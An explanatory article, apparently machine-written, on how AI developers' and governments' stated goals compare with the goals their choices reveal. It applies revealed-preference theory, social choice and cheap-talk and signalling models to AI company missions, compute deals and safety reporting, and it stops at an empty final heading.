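# Stated and revealed success criteria of AI developers and governments

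## What AI developers and governments say would count as success

A success criterion is the standard someone uses to judge whether an undertaking has worked. Most of the companies and governments that steer advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have written theirs down, the companies in missions, charters and stock-market filings, and the governments in laws and national plans. These are their stated criteria. Their revealed criteria are what they seem to treat as success when their goals conflict. An observer can try to infer these from how a company or government spends money, which laws it lobbies for, when it releases products and how it treats rivals. The stated and revealed criteria may agree, and checking whether they do starts with the wording of the stated goals and a few terms that run through all of them.

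### Developers, compute, weights and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026, the usual list outside China is OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, the Google division that makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and later merged into his rocket company, SpaceX. Several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, train models that are nearly as capable.

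Staying on that list takes compute, the computing power a company uses to train, run and study its models, and compute is expensive enough to shape most of a developer's other decisions. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before first selling shares to the public. According to the *Los Angeles Times* column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it had by then signed deals for chips and data centres worth roughly $500 billion, some of them running for ten years. Anthropic can't cancel these deals and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

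Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to users. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps them private sells access to the model and can cut off a user or repair a fault. Publishing them, a practice known as open weights, lets anyone download and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to publish the weights of GPT-2, an early text generator. Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, a statement he issued as OpenAI's chief executive, calls that caution "a misplaced worry".

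A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since written their own. The basic rule is that if tests show a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must put certain protections in place before going further.

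### Missions, targets and measures

Statements about success vary in precision. A mission describes an end state, usually with no date. A target specifies a result and a date. A measure is an observation that an outsider can use to check whether the company hit the target.

Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards on its models. In February 2026 it set a safety goal of building an internal method that would find such weaknesses at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic planned to judge success with a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as complete as of 6 October, after the company compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

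Anthropic's bug-hunting goal is concrete and measurable, although the company assessed the result itself. The goal is also much narrower than Anthropic's stated mission of benefiting humanity, and the connection between them rests on a belief that better safeguards will make people better off. Anthropic could meet many such goals and still fail at its mission if that belief is wrong or if another part of its business does more harm than the safeguards prevent.

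### The companies' goals

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it would also consider this mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve it. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits OpenAI to spreading the benefits broadly, doing the research needed to make AGI safe, staying at the cutting edge of capability and cooperating with other institutions. It also states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's annual filings and found that in 2016 and 2017 the company described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

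Altman's statement of April 2026 keeps OpenAI's mission and adds five principles. Democratization means resisting the concentration of power. Empowerment means giving users wide freedom to pursue their own ends, within limits that prevent serious harm. Universal prosperity requires cheap and plentiful AI, and therefore a great deal of infrastructure. Resilience means working with governments and other companies against new risks such as engineered pathogens, and adaptability means being ready to change position as evidence comes in. OpenAI (2026) repeated the list in June as the basis of its public policy agenda, and another of its statements described the safer future as "one where power is broadly distributed". If the aim is to get capable AI to as many people as possible, then selling more of the product is itself progress on the mission.

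Anthropic has a purpose with legal standing. It is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, the purpose reads "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The original text of 2021, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced from the Delaware incorporation papers, had "cultural, social and technological improvement" where the current one has "long-term benefit". Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, breaks the purpose into five "pillars", each phrased as a state of the world:

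1. "The technical problems of AI safety are solved." Companies can develop and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm.
2. "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law." Developers everywhere work safely, and regulators enforce it.
3. "AI strengthens democracy and global stability." Democracies hold the lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace.
4. "AI expands prosperity and human flourishing." Unprecedented growth gives every person the means to pursue a good life.
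5. "AI's benefits are shared by everyone." The gains and the opportunities reach people in all parts of the world.

This is more informative than the charter, because a company that says it wants safety "backstopped by law" could later be shown to have lobbied against that aim. The evidence of progress is weaker. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, cites as "concrete proof" that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day, and that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. These figures measure useful work, but they come with no level below which Anthropic would conclude that it was failing, and they don't show anything the company gave up.

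The other frontier developers describe their goals more briefly. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that the company wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, meaning an assistant that is more capable than any human and works for its individual owner. Musk launched xAI with the aim of understanding "the true nature of the universe", a goal with no stated beneficiary.

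### The governments' goals

National goals differ in that most of them concern a country's position relative to other countries. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump administration in July 2025, aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" through faster innovation, more data centres and energy, and diplomacy that spreads American technology to allies. The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 aims for leading AI companies at home, as well as AI that raises growth and improves public services. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

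All the companies listed could in principle fulfil their missions at once, but the American and Chinese goals conflict because each country aims to be first. This affects how each government will value caution. A rule that slows all countries equally doesn't change a national lead, but a rule that slows only one's own country counts as a loss, however many accidents it prevents. Anthropic's third pillar is partly competitive in the same way, because democracies can hold the lead only if others do not.

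### Why conduct cannot contradict a vague goal

The goal "benefits all of humanity" rules out very little, so a developer's conduct can rarely conflict with it. The phrase leaves open whether every person must gain or only the total, how long the gain may take to arrive, and what to compare it with. The choice of comparison causes the most trouble because it lets a developer count either releasing or withholding a risky model as a benefit. The developer can compare a release with a world in which a less careful rival got there first, or compare holding the model back with the accidents that a release would have caused.

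Some goals also specify the means. OpenAI argues in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to address AGI's impact. If an observer accepts this, no amount of spending on more capable models can count against the mission. Altman applies the same reasoning to purchases that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue, and attributes them to a belief in universal prosperity. He may well be sincere, but a company that wanted only market share would buy the same compute and could give the same explanation.

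The difficulty surfaced in a late 2026 exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz set out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed its compute deals, its in-house chip team, its abandonment of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and a draft bill that would override much state AI law. Amodei answered by listing its support for a California AI safety law, its delayed release of a powerful model, its backing for export controls, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the items on Amodei's list required substantial sacrifices. A determined reader could reconcile every item on either list with "long-term benefit of humanity", or explain it by an ulterior motive.

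Legal status is a limited guide to what a company will count as success. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public purpose, but no formula sets the weights. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the company keeps wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the effect of the legal form with Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other things. The form therefore widens the set of choices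 that directors can defend, but an outsider still cannot tell in advance which one they will make.

What developers leave out of their stated goals also matters. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, told Fortune that neither OpenAI's foundation nor the business under it explicitly mentions safety in its mission, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it".

There is a fair case for vague goals. Nobody writing in 2018 could foresee the AI industry of 2026, and a rigid promise might have forced a company into something foolish. Altman makes a similar point about GPT-2, where OpenAI took a cautious position, decided it had been mistaken, and moved on. This explains why sincere people write vague goals, but insincere people write them too, so the wording alone doesn't show whether the writer is sincere.

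### Turning "benefits all of humanity" into a testable claim

A goal such as benefiting humanity becomes testable if a company says what it would give up for it, and when. OpenAI's Charter does this for a situation in which humanity's interest and the company's conflict, a late race to AGI that leaves no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI commits to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. The Charter suggests that this commitment could take effect when the project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

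Together these amount to a claim that if a safety-conscious rival is ahead of OpenAI and has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. The claim would be false if those conditions held and OpenAI kept training a competing model, however much good that model did.

OpenAI gives the two-year odds only as a "typical" condition and leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. It does not say who estimates the odds or who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, so it could avoid the promise by never accepting any rival as value-aligned. A tighter version might have an outside panel publish the odds each quarter, judge rivals against a written list of safety practices, and give OpenAI ninety days to announce terms once the odds pass the threshold.

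Even that version would need careful reading. Until the condition holds, the promise does not require anything of OpenAI, so the company's continued competition is no evidence either way. If OpenAI did break the promise, the breach alone would not explain why. The company might care less about the mission than it had said, or it might believe, rightly or wrongly, that the rival was unsafe. Its investors and debts might also have left it unable to afford to stop.

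The Charter clause is unusual in putting one goal above another. Altman can imagine periods when OpenAI will "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", but he does not say how much, or who would decide. Anthropic wants the technical problems of safety solved and democracies in the lead, but has not said which it would choose if the lead ended before the problems were solved. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and legal experts quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) already had such a case in mind, a decision to delay a risky model when the delay would hurt the share price. The stated criteria don't settle which goal would take priority in such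 a case, so the evidence has to come from what companies and governments do.

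## Inferring goals from choices

In 1938, the American economist Paul Samuelson introduced a formal method for inferring what shoppers want from what they buy. Economists had explained purchases by utility, the satisfaction a person gets from a good, which nobody could measure. Samuelson instead used facts that anyone could record, such as a shopper's purchases, the prices and how much money the shopper had. Economists now call this method revealed preference and also apply it beyond shopping. Its basic inference is that an actor prefers what it chose to what it could have chosen instead.

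An observer can infer an actor's goals from its choices only by knowing which other options it had. If a shopper buys bread but can't afford cake, the purchase doesn't show that they prefer bread. Similarly, an AI company that doesn't own a chip factory may want one but be unable to get it.

### The weak axiom

Samuelson's test of consistency, which economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference, compares purchases in pairs. Suppose a buyer chooses one combination of goods, A, when it could have afforded another, B. The buyer breaks the axiom if it chooses B on another occasion when it could have afforded A. Buying B when A is too expensive does not break the axiom, because B may then be the best combination the buyer can afford.

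Suppose an AI company buys only capability research, which makes its models more powerful, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause harm. A pair such as (80, 20) stands for 80 units of capability research and 20 units of safety research.

| | Price of capability research | Price of safety research | Budget | What the company bought | What it could have bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
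| Year 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | (80, 20) for 100 | (70, 30) for 100 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 2 | 130 | (70, 30) for 130 | (80, 20) for 120 |

In year 1 the company bought (80, 20) when it could have had (70, 30) for the same money, so it apparently likes (80, 20) at least as much. By year 2 the price of safety research has doubled, perhaps because few people can do it, and the budget has risen to 130. Buying (80, 20) again would cost 80 + 2 × 20 = 120, leaving 10 to spend on more of either kind of research. The company instead buys (70, 30), which costs 70 + 2 × 30 = 130. Since it could have had (80, 20) and something extra, it must like (70, 30) strictly better than (80, 20). No single ranking fits both purchases, so the company has broken the axiom.

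Buying more safety research is not a violation in itself. If the company had spent its 130 on 72 units of capability research and 29 of safety research, the two purchases would not conflict, because it could not have afforded those 101 units in year 1. A company that always put 80% of its money into capability research would have bought 104 units of it in year 2 and only 13 of safety research.

If the observer has the prices and options right, something about the company changed between the two years. It may have come to care more about safety. Its goals may have stayed the same while its beliefs changed, for instance because a test showed that its models were more dangerous than its managers had thought. Or different groups of people, each with consistent preferences, may have made the two decisions. The observer needs evidence beyond the axiom to tell which of these happened.

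The observer may also be wrong about which options were available. If a new law required every AI company to do at least 30 units of safety research, (80, 20) was not available in year 2 and the violation disappears. Small errors in the prices can have the same effect. If safety research really cost 1.05 a unit in year 1, the company spent 101 on (80, 20), while (70, 30) would have cost 101.50, so the company may not have had the money for it. No outsider knows a real developer's research prices to within 5%, and it isn't even clear what a unit of safety research would be.

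### Afriat's theorem

Companies buy more than two goods and make more than two choices, so their choices can form a loop even if no two of them conflict directly. For example, a company might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, worked out when a list of purchases is free of such inconsistency. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state the theorem in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a buyer with a continuous and increasing utility function could have made all the purchases if and only if they contain no loop with a strict preference. A utility function is a rule that gives a higher number to a combination of goods the buyer likes better. "Increasing" means that the buyer always prefers more of a good, and "continuous" means that the numbers don't jump.

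The theorem comes with an arithmetical check. For each purchase, try to find a utility number U and a positive number λ, which stands for how much the buyer values an extra unit of money at that moment. For any two purchases, the utility of the one must not exceed the utility of the other plus λ times the difference in their cost, with λ and the prices taken from the occasion of the other. Applied to the AI company, the prices of year 1 require

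U₂ ≤ U₁ + λ₁ × (100 − 100) = U₁,

and the prices of year 2 require

U₁ ≤ U₂ + λ₂ × (120 − 130) = U₂ − 10λ₂.

Since λ₂ is positive, U₁ must be smaller than U₂, but the year 1 prices require U₁ to be at least as large. No values of U₁ and U₂ satisfy both conditions, so no stable utility function of this kind explains what the company did.

A buyer can pass the consistency check without showing much about its goals. If prices stay the same and a company's budget doubles every year, it could not have afforded this year's purchases last year, so the two years' choices can never conflict. Frontier developers' budgets have grown very fast, so there are few places in their spending records where an inconsistency could appear.

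Passing the test also doesn't show why a company bought the research. Afriat's theorem guarantees only that some ranking of research combinations fits the record. A company that wants to cure diseases and one that wants the largest market share could both rank (80, 20) above (70, 30), because both need powerful models and neither wants an accident. To infer either purpose, an observer has to know what the company thought the research would lead to.

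### Sen's objections

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long criticized inferring preferences from choices. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) argued that the approach assumes too little, because there are other ways to learn what people want, such as asking them. He argued that it also assumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. A company that delays a product may be weighing the risk of harm, its reputation, the morale of its staff and a promise to a regulator, and the delay alone doesn't show how much each counted.

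Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticised defining preference as whatever a person chooses. On that definition, an egoist, an altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility as long as they are consistent. Sen calls this an "enchanted world of definitions". The reasoning is circular, since preferences explain behaviour and behaviour defines preferences. He grants that the theory still has content, because observers could in principle catch people being inconsistent, but notes that when time passes between two choices, it is hard to tell an inconsistency from a change of taste. The same difficulty applies to AI developers, whose big decisions are often months or years apart.

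If a company's true goal is defined as whatever the company does, its conduct can never conflict with that goal. A vague mission statement has the same fault. To compare a stated criterion with a revealed one, an observer needs evidence about the revealed criterion besides the conduct it is supposed to explain.

In the same essay Sen separates sympathy from commitment. Someone who feels sick at the thought of torture and acts to stop it is acting from sympathy, since stopping it also makes them feel better. Someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but acts because they think it is wrong, is acting from commitment. When people act from commitment, their choices may not show what is best for them. A company might keep an expensive promise because its leaders think promises are binding, even though they no longer want what they promised. An observer who saw only the kept promise would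 wrongly infer that they still wanted it.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Suppose a developer can either withhold a model or sell access to it, and withholds it. Later it can also publish the model's weights, and now it sells access. These choices are consistent if the developer's rule is never to take the riskiest option available. An observer who didn't know the rule would report an inconsistency, because withholding was possible both times.

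These problems rule out inferring a company's goal from one decision, or from a series of decisions with no other evidence, but choices are still useful. Sen's remedy is to use more kinds of information, and decisions that require the chooser to give something up remain a large part of that information.

### What the chooser believed

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that choices reveal preferences only to someone who already knows the chooser's beliefs. Romeo would much rather live with Juliet than die, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead. Anyone who ignored this belief would conclude that he preferred death to life with Juliet, who is in fact alive.

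Something similar happens when a company justifies its work by pointing to careless rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks its own work carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. It thinks that if it stops, a careless rival will take its place with probability q, and that the rival's work would carry a 20% risk. It sees no risk if nobody takes its place. The risk from stopping is then 20% × q. A developer that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would continue if q were above one half and stop if q were below it, while one that cared only about profit would continue whatever q was.

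An observer who sees only that the developer continued can't tell which of these motives it had. But suppose internal documents from the time show that the developer estimated q at 0.2. By that estimate, stopping would have cut the risk from 10% to 4%. Knowing this, the observer can conclude from the developer's choice to continue that something besides avoiding catastrophe mattered to it.

People's interests can shape their beliefs. A company that profits from continuing has a motive to think its rivals are careless, and its staff may sincerely come to believe it. A forecast that managers wrote for their own use before a decision is therefore better evidence than the explanation they published afterwards.

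### When the chooser is many people

Samuelson's shopper is one person, but a company has founders, directors, investors and staff who want different things, and a government has ministries, parties and voters. A group's choices can be inconsistent even if each member's choices are consistent.

Suppose a board of three, Ada, Ben and Carl, must decide whether to release, delay or cancel a risky model. Ada ranks the options release, delay, cancel. Ben's order is delay, cancel, release, and Carl's is cancel, release, delay. In a vote between release and delay, release wins with the votes of Ada and Carl. Delay beats cancel with the votes of Ada and Ben, and cancel beats release with the votes of Ben and Carl, so the board's majority preferences form a loop. If the board votes on release and delay first, and then puts the winner against cancel, it will cancel the model. If it starts with delay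 and cancel, it will release the model. Whoever sets the agenda therefore decides the outcome, and an observer can infer little from it about what the board as a whole prefers.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking works for all possible rankings, respects unanimous preferences and compares two options only by how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that such a rule can guarantee a consistent group ranking only by making one member a dictator. Relaxing the consistency requirement doesn't remove the difficulty, since the main formal result of Sen's 1993 paper is a version of Arrow's theorem without that requirement. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) argues that the joke that a camel is a horse designed by a committee is too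 kind to committees, because one that tried to reflect all its members' wishes might produce something that was half a horse and half something else.

Consistency is more likely where one person is in control, as Mark Zuckerberg is at Meta through his majority of the shareholder votes, than where several groups share power. Inconsistency in a government or a divided company may therefore not be a sign of bad faith.

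### Finding out what states want

Political scientists face all of these problems when they ask what a country wants. Frieden (1999), in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations*, begins by separating preferences from strategies. An actor's preferences are its ranking of the possible outcomes. Its strategy is how it tries to get as close as possible to the outcome it ranks highest, given what other actors are likely to do.

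His example is a firm that wants protection from foreign competitors. The firm prefers a quota, which limits the quantity of imports, to a tariff, which taxes them, and prefers either to no protection. The government would rather have free trade, but it also dislikes turning down a firm that asks for help, so it will grant a tariff if asked but refuse a quota. Knowing this, the firm asks for a tariff, and the government grants it. An outsider who inferred preferences from these acts would wrongly conclude that both like tariffs best. By the same logic, an AI company that lobbies for a weak safety law might want a strong one but think it has no chance of passing, or might want no law at all but fear a stronger one.

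Whether a goal counts as a preference or a strategy depends on where the analysis starts. In Frieden's example, a firm wants profit, so it seeks protection from imports. It would like a quota for that purpose, but it can't get one, so it asks for a tariff. Each step is a strategy for achieving the goal before it and a goal for the step after it. A claim about an AI developer's revealed criterion also has to specify which level it describes. "The company wants to build the most capable model" may be true and still leave open whether the company wants the model for money, prestige or its mission.

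Frieden describes three ways to establish preferences, and scholars can combine them.

The simplest way to identify an actor's preferences is to assume them. Economists assume that firms want profit, and this works well enough because firms in a market are fairly alike. States differ more and care about many more things, from trade and defence to religion and immigration, and scholars don't agree on one goal that all states share. Assuming preferences is safest when an issue has only one dimension. Frieden, for example, thinks it reasonable to assume that in debt negotiations debtors want to pay as little as possible and creditors want to receive as much as possible. AI policy has several dimensions, since a government may want growth, military advantage, safe products and jobs all at once.

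Observing preferences means inferring them from what officials do and say. Most people do this when they ask what a government "really" wants, but Frieden warns that behaviour always reflects both an actor's goals and its response to the setting. German leaders made many peaceful declarations in the years before the Second World War. A scholar who took these at face value would conclude that Germany wanted peace, when its leaders may have wanted expansion and hoped to lull their opponents. The reasoning can also be circular. If American bargaining positions are the evidence that America prefers free trade, that preference can't then explain those positions. Frieden accepts that observation is often the best method available, particularly when scholars can use archives and interviews.

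Deducing preferences means using a theory to predict them from an actor's circumstances. If unprofitable firms benefit most from protection, a scholar can look at a firm's profits and predict its view of tariffs before seeing what it lobbies for. Frieden prefers this method because the evidence for the goal is separate from the behaviour that the goal is meant to explain. For AI, one might predict that a government with several frontier developers at home will resist international rules that slow them, and that a government whose citizens mostly use foreign models will favour such rules. But the prediction is only as good as the theory, and theories about firms are much better than theories about nations. To get from firms' preferences to a nation's, a scholar also needs to explain how the country's politics turns many private interests into one policy, which is the same problem as with Ada,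 Ben and Carl.

One error Frieden also describes is confusing goals with circumstances. Some scholars of international relations write that states seek power, without settling whether states want power for its own sake or whether a dangerous world forces them to seek it. The same question applies to America's AI Action Plan, which sets dominance as a goal. The plan's wording fits both dominance as an end in itself and dominance as a means to security that Washington would give up if it had a reliable agreement with Beijing.

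Another error is to explain every outcome by someone's preferences, often by assuming that whoever gained must have caused it. People make this mistake about AI when they take a company's growth as proof that it never cared about anything else. The opposite error is to explain every outcome by circumstances, without asking what the actors wanted. A developer makes it when it blames competition for each step and never says what it would do if the competition eased. Formal models of races address this question by showing how actors with given goals would behave under different degrees of rivalry.

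### Five questions about any choice

*Strategic Choice and International Relations* (Lake and Powell, 1999), the volume that contains Frieden's chapter, describes a strategic situation by its actors and their setting. The actors have preferences and beliefs, and the setting consists of the actions open to them and the information they have. To infer the preferences, an observer therefore has to establish everything else. Adding the problem of group decisions gives five questions.

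1. What did the actor choose? The answer should be an act with a date, such as signing a contract, and not the actor's description of it.
2. What else could it have chosen? An option counts only if the actor could have taken it at the time, at a cost that the observer can at least estimate.
3. What did the actor believe would follow from each option? Private documents from before the decision are the best evidence, and public explanations after it are the weakest.
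4. What constrained it? Rivals, laws, lenders and earlier contracts can all remove an option or make it more expensive.
5. Who decided? A chief executive, a divided board and a legislature can produce the same decision for very different reasons, and the people in charge may have changed since the last comparable choice.

Anthropic's compute contracts illustrate how much an observer can infer about a company's goals from its choices. The company irrevocably committed itself to payments worth about fifteen years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. The alternative was presumably smaller or shorter contracts, though suppliers may have refused to offer them or charged much more. The directors must have expected revenue to grow enormously, but a company with that expectation might have signed either because it wanted only profit or because it thought the world safer with Anthropic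 at the frontier. Competition for the same chips limited the time available for caution, and the directors of a public benefit corporation could legally consider more than the shareholders' interests.

The contracts therefore don't reveal which of these goals Anthropic had, but they do show that its directors accepted a serious financial risk to have that capacity. If Anthropic one day declines to slow down because it has to pay for its chips, the payments will be a real constraint, but one the company took on when it signed. The decision to sign, made while Anthropic still had the freedom to slow down, is therefore better evidence of how much it valued that freedom.

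## When a statement carries information

To infer a goal from a choice, an observer needs to know what the chooser believed, and often the only evidence is what the chooser said. Companies and governments can gain from misleading people, so an observer has to decide how much weight to give their words. Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. A costly signal is an act or promise that an insincere actor would lose too much by copying. Cheap talk can still be informative, and some acts that require large sacrifices are not.

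### Why free talk can inform

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe Sally, who is applying to a firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job for an able person and an undemanding one that an able person would find boring and do badly. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will tell Rayco the truth, and Rayco can believe her. She could claim either high or low ability just as easily, but Rayco acts on what she says, and putting her in the wrong job would hurt her too.

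Now suppose the demanding job pays so much better that Sally wants it whatever her ability. She would say she is able whether or not she is, so her claim carries no information about her ability.

An AI developer may or may not share its audience's interests. A developer that tells customers which tasks its model does badly usually shares theirs, since a customer who relies on the model for the wrong task will soon cancel. A developer that tells legislators a safety rule is unnecessary might say so whether or not it was true.

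### Talk between parties who partly agree

Most cases fall between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a sender with private information and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different things, in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Jiang (2025) works through a standard version in the lecture notes *Module 4*, and this version also fits an AI company reporting to a regulator.

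Let m be the safety of a new model, from 0 to 1. The company knows m, while the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. The regulator decides how widely the company may release the model, a number y. The regulator wants y to equal m, so its loss is (y − m)². The company wants a wider release, so its loss is (y − (m + b))², where b is the company's bias.

Suppose b is 0.1, meaning the company wants the regulator to act as if its model's safety were 0.1 higher than it is. If the regulator believed exact figures, a company whose model had a safety of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the company would report 0.7. No exact figure can be credible, because the company would inflate its figure further to offset any such correction.

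A vaguer report can be. Suppose the company says "low" when m is below some cut c and "high" when it is above. The regulator's best reply is the middle of the range, so it chooses c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". A company exactly at the cut must like the two replies equally, or companies just to one side of it would switch messages. Its ideal release, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

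c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3, and the regulator replies with 0.15 to a report below the cut and 0.65 to a report above it. A company whose model has a safety of 0.2 would like a release of 0.3. It can exaggerate only by reporting that its model is above the cut, but it tells the truth because 0.15 is closer to what it wants than 0.65 is.

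In Jiang's general formula, the i-th cut is a₁ × i + 2i(i − 1)b, where a₁ is the first cut, and the last cut must equal 1. With b at 0.1, three messages would require 3a₁ + 1.2 = 1, which makes a₁ negative, so at most two messages are possible. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Company's bias b | Most messages possible | Where the cuts fall | Regulator's average loss |
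|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

If only one message is possible, the regulator learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the company says. The company's average loss is the regulator's plus b², so the company would also be better off if it could be more believable.

In this model, bias is the difference between what the company and the regulator would want if they knew the same facts, and it does not imply dishonesty. A company may want a wider release because it earns the revenue while other people suffer the accidents, or because it sincerely thinks delay causes deaths. Two companies with the same bias send the same messages even if their motives differ, so the regulator can't tell from the message which motive a company has.

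At a bias of 0.1, "low" is the more informative message. It narrows the model's safety to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. An admission of danger from a company that wants to release its product is therefore more precise than a reassurance. If a company instead gained by making its model look dangerous, the cut would move to 0.7, and its warnings would become the vaguer message.

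There is also always an equilibrium, a stable pattern of behaviour, in which the regulator ignores whatever the company says and the company has no reason to say anything meaningful. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think this prediction is absurd when the parties share a language and their interests match. They argue that people normally start from the usual meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

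A second informed speaker can help a receiver learn the truth. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a case in which two senders both know the truth and the receiver can respond to any disagreement with an action that both dislike. Neither sender can then do better than tell the truth. A regulator might ask a company and an outside evaluator for separate reports and block the release if they conflict. Wolitzky notes that assuming such an action exists is not necessarily realistic. An evaluator that wanted the release blocked could get that result by contradicting the company.

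Penalties for lying can also make a statement informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies cases between talk that carries no penalty for lying and disclosures that cannot be false. Much of what companies publish falls between these extremes. Investors can sue over a false statement in a prospectus, so a risk that a developer describes there deserves more weight than the same words in a blog post.

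### Signals that only the sincere can afford

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act can be informative because of its cost. In his example, a worker who finds study easy gets a degree that a less able worker would find too burdensome, so employers can tell them apart even if the degree teaches nothing useful. The condition is

cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere.

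Suppose there are two AI developers, one careful and one careless, and customers can't tell which is which. The figures below are invented and could be in millions of dollars.

| Possible signal | Cost to the careful developer | Cost to the careless developer | Benefit of being believed | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let outside evaluators delay any release | 20 | 80 | 50 | Only the careful one |
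| Publish a safety policy | 2 | 3 | 50 | Both |
| Pause all development for a year | 60 | 90 | 50 | Neither |
| Let outside evaluators delay any release, after the market has grown | 20 | 80 | 200 | Both |

The careful developer loses little by letting evaluators delay releases, because its models usually pass. The careless one would lose 80 to gain 50, so it refuses, and customers can tell which developer is which. Publishing a safety policy is worthwhile for both, so customers who thought the two equally likely to be careful still think so after reading the policies. Even the careful developer would lose more from the year-long pause than it would gain.

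The last row matters most in a fast-growing industry. The evaluators and their costs are unchanged, but being believed is now worth 200, so the careless developer also lets them in. Customers are safer because the evaluators still do their work, but customers can no longer infer that a developer is careful from its letting evaluators in. An observer who judged an act costly in 2022 should therefore check whether it was still costly in 2026, compared with what a good reputation could earn by then.

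Spence later described another mechanism, familiar from warranties, that relies on buyers seeing a product's quality after the sale. Suppose a developer promises to pay for a harm costing 1,000, and the yearly chance of that harm is 1% for a careful developer and 10% for a careless one. The promise costs the careful developer an average of 10 a year and the careless one 100. If making it brings in 50 a year, only the careful developer gains by offering it. This can't work for the worst risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

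### Tying hands and sinking costs

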